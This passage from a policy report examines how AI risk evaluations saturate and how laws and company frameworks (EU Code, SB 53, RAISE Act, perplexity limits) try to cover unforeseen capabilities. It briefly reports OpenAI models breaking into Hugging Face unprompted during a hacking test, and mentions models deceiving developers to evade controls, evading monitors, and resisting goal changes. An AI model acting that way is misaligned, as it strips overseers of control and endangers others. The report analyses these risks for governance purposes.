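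That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the set. A model that solved every sound problem and none of these would score about 84%, so a score of 80.9% was only about 3 points below the real ceiling. Some of the leading models had probably got that close with help from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, which are public. Nobody could tell from a model's score how much the flaws had lowered it or memorised answers had raised it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores from the test on 23 February 2026, 18 months after releasing it, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

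Errors of this size would make it impossible to measure high reliability. METR (2026) estimated in January that measuring the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time (its 99% horizon) would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

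### Anthropic's biology tests and scaling buffer

Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" in biology is an example of saturation in tests for a dangerous capability. The company can no longer learn much from a model passing the quick tests. Suppose one model in five could really help a novice make a weapon, and every such model passes a quiz. If only 10% of the other models pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 71%. If 95% of the others pass, it raises the chance only to 21%.

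Laboratory trials measure the risk more directly, because researchers can watch whether novices with a model's help complete the work, but they are slow. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a trial that takes ten months from recruitment to results would describe a model four releases old. A finding that the old model gave dangerous help would still apply to the newer ones, which are probably at least as capable, but the company would learn almost nothing about the model it is about to release from a finding that the old one gave little help. Anthropic wrote that the science of evaluation was not developed enough to give "dispositive answers".

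Anthropic's 2023 policy tried to deal with the problem of timing by calling for a sixfold "scaling buffer", so that testers would be warned while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish this margin. It had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" because it had no techniques for predicting a buffer with confidence. Testers would have needed to know how quickly ability grows between the warning and the dangerous level, which they can't work out from one model's score. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need numerical predictions later.

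Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown 35-fold a year on average. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last about six months. In the same update, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushing them. It also tested models after large increases in effective compute, but the six-month schedule alone would have left no margin even if the buffer had been real.

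### Harder tasks, trials and real use

Designers can add harder tasks, but they have to keep doing it. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. A suite with enough one-week tasks for today's models would need ten-week tasks by next November. Few evaluators could pay several professionals to spend ten weeks on each task, so they will probably have to estimate how long the tasks take people. Long jobs also tend to involve other people, whereas METR designed its tasks for one person working alone. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and reviewers grade, which keeps the answers out of training data but takes a great deal of expert time.

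Uplift trials measure how much better people work with a model's help. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the researchers scored running time instead of counting passes, a better model could still show an improvement. The trial compared two models on one task, though, so it doesn't measure how much faster AI makes a company's research overall. By the time METR published the paper on 30 November, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2.

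Staff surveys are much cheaper, can cover a whole company in a week and can't run out of hard tasks, but people misjudge their own speed. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed that the tools had made them 20% faster. Models have improved a lot since then, and AI tools would probably speed up the same work now, but it's less clear that people have become better at estimating the effect.

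Observing models in real work avoids artificial tasks, and models have so far done poorly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on jobs its staff give them than on METR's original tasks. The investor Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a real task can be for models to succeed 80% of the time. Faisal reports his estimates as about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were roughly five hours for Google and 11 hours for OpenAI, which are 33 and 41 times higher.

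These findings are good evidence that a week-long horizon doesn't mean a model can do a week of an employee's work. They are less reassuring about hacking, because an attack on a computer either works or doesn't. That makes hacking much more like the tasks models do best than office work, which may depend on knowing what a manager wants. Real use also can't serve as an early test for weapons, because the first clear observation might be an attack.

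Close observation also needs a company's cooperation. During its eleven weeks of inquiry at Anthropic, METR saw evidence that no outside test could have provided. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so they still had to make a judgement.

### Acting when nobody can rule an ability out

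A company can also decide in advance what to do when its tests are inconclusive. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, staff treat a threshold as reached unless they have good evidence that the model is below it. Anthropic did this when it activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI did something similar when it tightened security around Astra before confirming the Critical rating. The rule makes saturation less dangerous because a company whose tests have become too easy has to add protection, and cannot cite the lack of proof as a reason to carry on.

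It also produces false alarms. In the biology example above, where the quiz hardly distinguishes between models, nearly four out of five models that pass would get safeguards they didn't need. That can still be acceptable, because blocking dangerous biology questions inconveniences only a few researchers, and Anthropic found this reasonable. The same error rate would be hard to defend if every alarm halted development for months.

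The rule works less well as a warning to others, because Anthropic found that a company's failure to rule something out is a weak argument for asking others to accept the burden. A company that applies the rule to every new model also stops learning which ones are dangerous, unless it keeps funding better tests after the safeguards are in place.

Staff still have to decide how much evidence is enough to rule out a capability, and their answer tends to depend on the consequences of the decision. A wrong judgement about whether Opus 4.6 could automate entry-level research would have made little difference, because Anthropic had promised to publish a sabotage report either way.

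## Drafting choices that keep coverage open

A "cannot rule out" rule works only for abilities that somebody has thought to test. To cover the rest, drafters have tried open-ended wording, definitions by harm, fixed review dates and limits tied to a general measure of ability. Each makes the law less certain, gives companies more discretion or adds costs that small developers can least afford.

### The European search for unlisted risks

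The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Measure 2.1 also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks from each model.

Staff first list candidate risks under five broad headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must draw on the Code's examples, which include public mental health, the environment and concentration of power. They must also consider incidents and near misses with similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel. The AI Office can therefore get every signatory to consider a new risk without amending the Code. Staff then analyse each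 candidate, including how fast the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it, and decide which ones are systemic.

Suppose staff suspect that their model could make millions of lonely people so dependent on it that their mental health suffers. The risk belongs on the first list, but to count as systemic it must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. An older chatbot can also keep a lonely person talking, so staff could reasonably drop the risk for failing the first condition. They could also keep it, arguing that a more persuasive model makes the problem much worse. The Code tells them to resolve doubts in good faith, according to how probable and severe the harm is.

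Providers that find a fifth risk have an incentive to drop it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a provider must repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable. A fifth risk therefore adds another condition to meet before release, unlike Google's tracked levels, which carry lighter duties.

The *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from November 2024, named six risks, including automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. By the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, in March 2025, the drafters had cut the list to four and made many other risks optional, which drew protests from members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act. The final text restored a duty to draw on those other risks. It still lists automated AI research as a possible source of risk, and its definition of loss of control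 mentions models that create or improve other models on their own. Discrimination is now only one of the examples for the wider search for risks beyond the named list.

So far the search has not visibly produced a fifth risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists only the Code's four, and Google's framework covers nothing outside them. Signatories give the AI Office unredacted copies of their frameworks, so a company may have identified another risk without publishing it. The Code's list of named risks has had a clearer effect, because it brought manipulation back into OpenAI's documents.

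The search may have found little because the four named risks are so broad. Loss of control alone includes self-replication, deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals, which covers most of what NIST set aside in 2024. OpenAI's wording suggests another reason, since the company uses one definition of systemic risk for European and Californian law and illustrates it with California's figures for deaths and financial damage. Staff who have those figures in mind are unlikely to look for slow damage to mental health, even though the definition does not exclude other harms.

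The Code also requires each signatory to estimate, for every risk with defined tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The signatory must explain its assumptions, and can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. This prevents a company from calling a capability distant without estimating when it will arrive. Signatories also accept that they should extrapolate from current trends where data are lacking, which is nearly the opposite of NIST's evidence requirement.

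These choices leave signatories with less legal certainty. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a company that excludes a risk in good faith can't be sure that officials will agree. Smaller firms may get simpler procedures and exemptions from some reporting, but the Code does not guarantee them an exemption from looking for risks.

### Definitions by harm in California and New York

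California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk mainly by the result: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

The harm must also come from certain kinds of conduct. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. The comparison with crimes leaves the most room for new capabilities because it doesn't specify the model's method. The definition would cover a model that stole $1 billion through a technique not yet invented. It probably would not cover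 a market crash caused by a model's bad trading, because bad trading is not a crime.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but covered a much wider range of crimes than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how it works in practice.

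California's law has an 11-month track record. OpenAI copied the law's comparison with crimes almost word for word into its own definition of loss of control, so the wording has at least reached a document that staff use. It is harder to tell whether it has changed what they test. A California State Assembly analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks, so a developer with a weak method can comply by describing it accurately.

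Such wording leaves a lot of room for argument, as the duty to report incidents shows. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability. The company could argue that the test was designed to elicit attacks, and the state could reply that it wasn't designed to elicit an escape.

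A more serious limit is the computing threshold, because SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than this, and in many cases far less. His comparison covers a single training run, while the law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so some of these models may still exceed the threshold. Any that don't are outside the law's definition of a frontier model, however much harm they could do.

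In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature considered models below the compute threshold. It found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". It did not mention the possibility that a leading company's best models could use less compute than the threshold. The legislators kept the law narrow largely to spare small developers. Its main duties apply only to companies that have both a model above the threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue.

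### Chemical weapons outside the schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, has a much longer record. Its drafters knew that chemists would invent new poisons and that many existing ones have peaceful uses, such as chlorine for purifying drinking water. They therefore defined a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical or its precursor, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception applies only as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Separate lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals governments must routinely declare and open to inspection.

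| Chemical and event | On the schedules at the time? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl-type drugs, pumped into a Moscow theatre by Russian forces to end a siege, 2002 | No | Russia relied on an exception for law enforcement; member states rejected such uses in 2021 |
| Chlorine, Syrian civil war, from 2014 | No | International investigators attributed several attacks to Syrian forces |
| A Novichok nerve agent, Salisbury, 2018 | No | Member states added two groups of these agents to the schedules, from June 2020 |
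| A related nerve agent, used on the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, 2020 | No | Inspectors confirmed that it was similar to the newly listed agents but not on the list |

In all four cases the Convention applied to the chemical without an amendment. The ban therefore covered the Salisbury poison from the start, but the schedules did not list it until 27 months after the attack. Navalny was poisoned with a closely related chemical two months after the schedules were expanded. The expanded schedules, written with Salisbury in mind, did not include that chemical, but the general definition covered both.

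The Moscow case shows that general wording can leave room for long disputes over what it covers. More than 120 hostages died, and member states took 19 years to agree that spraying such drugs did not count as law enforcement. The criterion also depends on purpose, which inspectors can't observe. The schedules are cruder, but a factory manager can use them to see exactly what to declare. The Convention needs both because the general wording sets the prohibition and the list makes routine checks possible.

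The Chemical Weapons Convention and the 2021 draft of the AI Act both define their scope by purpose, but with opposite defaults. The Convention covers every toxic chemical unless it is meant for a permitted purpose, whereas the draft Act applied its strict rules to a system only if its "intended purpose" was on a list. The draft Act's approach fared badly. A drafter could instead copy the Convention's default by covering every model above some general level of ability, and then exempting those that a developer can show are safe.

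The comparison is limited because a person has to decide to spray a nerve agent, whereas OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without being told to. A criterion based only on people's purposes would miss that case.

### The dispute over technology-neutral law

Lawyers call wording that does not depend on a particular technology "technology-neutral". The usual argument for it is that it still applies when technology changes. In 1988 the US Congress protected the privacy of people who rented "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". In 2012 a federal court in California ruled that "similar audio visual materials" could include streaming video, which let customers sue Hulu under the 1988 law.

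Neutral wording can also leave people unsure what the law requires. Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch legal scholar, raised this problem in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006). In American law, for example, it has been an offence since 1986 to exceed one's authorised access to a computer, whatever the computer or the method. Courts disagreed for years about whether this included an employee who looked something up at work for a private reason, until the Supreme Court decided in 2021 that it did not. Such uncertainty may lead a small company to give up a lawful product because, unlike a large one, it can't afford legal advice.

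In *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), a paper on copyright, Brad Greenberg argues that technology-neutral drafting also involves prediction, because drafters assume that new technologies will raise much the same problems as old ones. The AI Act supports his point. In 2021 the Commission called its definition of an AI system "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". The definition was broad, but the rules around it assumed that each system has a purpose.

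In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), Paul Ohm sees an advantage in tying a law to one technology. The law loses its effect when people move to another technology, and legislators then have to debate the question again. Ohm was writing about police powers to monitor communications, where a lapse in the law protects the public from the state. A lapse in AI safety duties exposes the public, and the companies that benefit from it have good reason to prolong the debate. His argument is therefore weaker for a duty to assess risks or report incidents than for rules that stop people from doing research or publishing models, which give officials powers they could misuse and legislators might well want to reconsider.

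### Review dates and the pace of change

Drafters who distrust broad wording can write a narrow rule and set a date to review it. Whether this keeps coverage open depends partly on how far models advance between reviews. The time horizon METR measures for AI models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025 and has lately doubled about every 3.6 months.

| Document | Interval | Next review | Growth in time horizon at the older rate | At the recent rate |
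|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks under the EU Code | 12 months at most | Varies by company | 3 times | 10 times |
| SB 53's definitions | 12 months | By 1 January 2027 | 3 times | 10 times |
| NIST's main risk framework (January 2023) | About five years | By 2028 | 380 times | 100,000 times |
| ISO/IEC 22989 (July 2022) | Five years at most | By 2027 | 380 times | 100,000 times |

A trend this steep is unlikely to hold for five years, so the largest figures are not forecasts. But even the older rate is too fast for a five-year review cycle. At that rate, the horizon would grow 380-fold between reviews, so a standard written when models can do an hour's work would next be reviewed when they can do more than two months' work. NIST and the ISO committee have in effect conceded this by starting to revise their documents early.

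California's review interval is much better, but the review is narrow. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so a new kind of harm would come up only if officials raised it themselves. McCandlish's disclosure about compute does fall within the review's scope, and it came four weeks before the first recommendations were due. Acting on those recommendations will take longer because the department can only advise, whereas the European Commission can amend its own compute threshold. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028.

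Review dates don't guarantee that anybody will act. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention hold a review conference every five years. The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov published the structures of Novichok agents in 2008, but the members held two more conferences without adding the agents to the Convention's schedules. They added them only in November 2019, after the Salisbury attack, in the first change to the schedules since the Convention took effect.

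The Code allows for this by tying reviews to events as well as dates. A signatory must reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. Samwald and colleagues give serious incidents, near misses and changes in a model's capabilities as examples of such grounds. The assessment must consider how the signatory expects to develop and use its models over the following 12 months, which removes some of the delay built into any review. The Hugging Face breach looks like grounds for an early reassessment. OpenAI responded by promising to revise its *Preparedness Framework*, but that is not the document it wrote to satisfy the Code.

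Each review also gives people who want weaker rules a chance to get them. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it had to meet it, and Europe's amending law of 2026 postponed duties that companies were about to face. The Code partly guards against quiet weakening by requiring a changelog that explains how and why a framework has changed. Frequent revision also burdens small developers, who have to read each version and work out what is different. A short annual review of a few definitions, with a full revision only after a trigger, would reduce that burden.

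### A limit based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit that would not name any ability in advance. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text, so developers could use a measure of prediction to decide when to stop and check. The LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities soon, does not know what they will be, and admits that "we may not be testing for them today".

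The measure is perplexity or its logarithm, which is the pretraining loss. Evaluators give a model some text and record the probability *p* it assigned to each token that came next. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, so lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would score ln 2, or about 0.69. Pachocki expects the new capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity between roughly 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 0.90, which corresponds to a typical probability of 41%.

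Developers would agree not to pass a first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring models. One milestone could be a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. If OpenAI's loss was near 0.90 in February 2026 and kept falling at the rate METR calculated for the months since, it would reach 0.70 around May 2027. This rough estimate suggests that developers have months to agree on a milestone and that a yearly review could miss the whole period.

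On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. So far, the proposal resembles OpenAI's halt clause, another promise to stop for which the company had not yet written the conditions.

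A perplexity threshold would capture progress that a compute threshold misses, because more efficient training lowers a model's loss without using more compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason. Developers can also measure perplexity before release. Anthropic's chart includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last of which was well ahead of its best public model.

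Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives his figures, which compare OpenAI's models on loss and on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column adds a hypothetical limit of 0.89.

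| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Under a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 | Stopped |

The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet likewise had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit would therefore have given almost no warning of reasoning models, the largest change of that period. This objection applies most strongly to a limit based on perplexity alone, whereas Pachocki had proposed "perplexity and other measurements".

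Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as strong. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI found a similar fault in its training after the Hugging Face breach. A limit that moved work from pretraining into such environments might make models more dangerous at the same level of ability.

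Developers also split text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models both have a loss of 1.08 per word. If one developer uses 1.2 tokens per word and the other 1.5, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72, and the second company would seem far closer to the limit. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this, but each company would still be testing on its own text. If they shared a text, someone independent would have to keep it secret, because a company that trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss.

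Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's general ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and verify the figures. These measures could support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research.

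These measures would probably track danger better than loss does, but two of them depend on someone having decided which abilities matter. If the next dangerous ability is neither evading monitors nor doing AI research, only the general score could reflect it, and that score comes from benchmarks that people have to keep replacing as models saturate them. Perplexity shows no sign of saturating, which is a good reason to keep it as one of several measures. A company that reached the limit on any one of them would then have to stop and look for new abilities, including ones nobody had listed.
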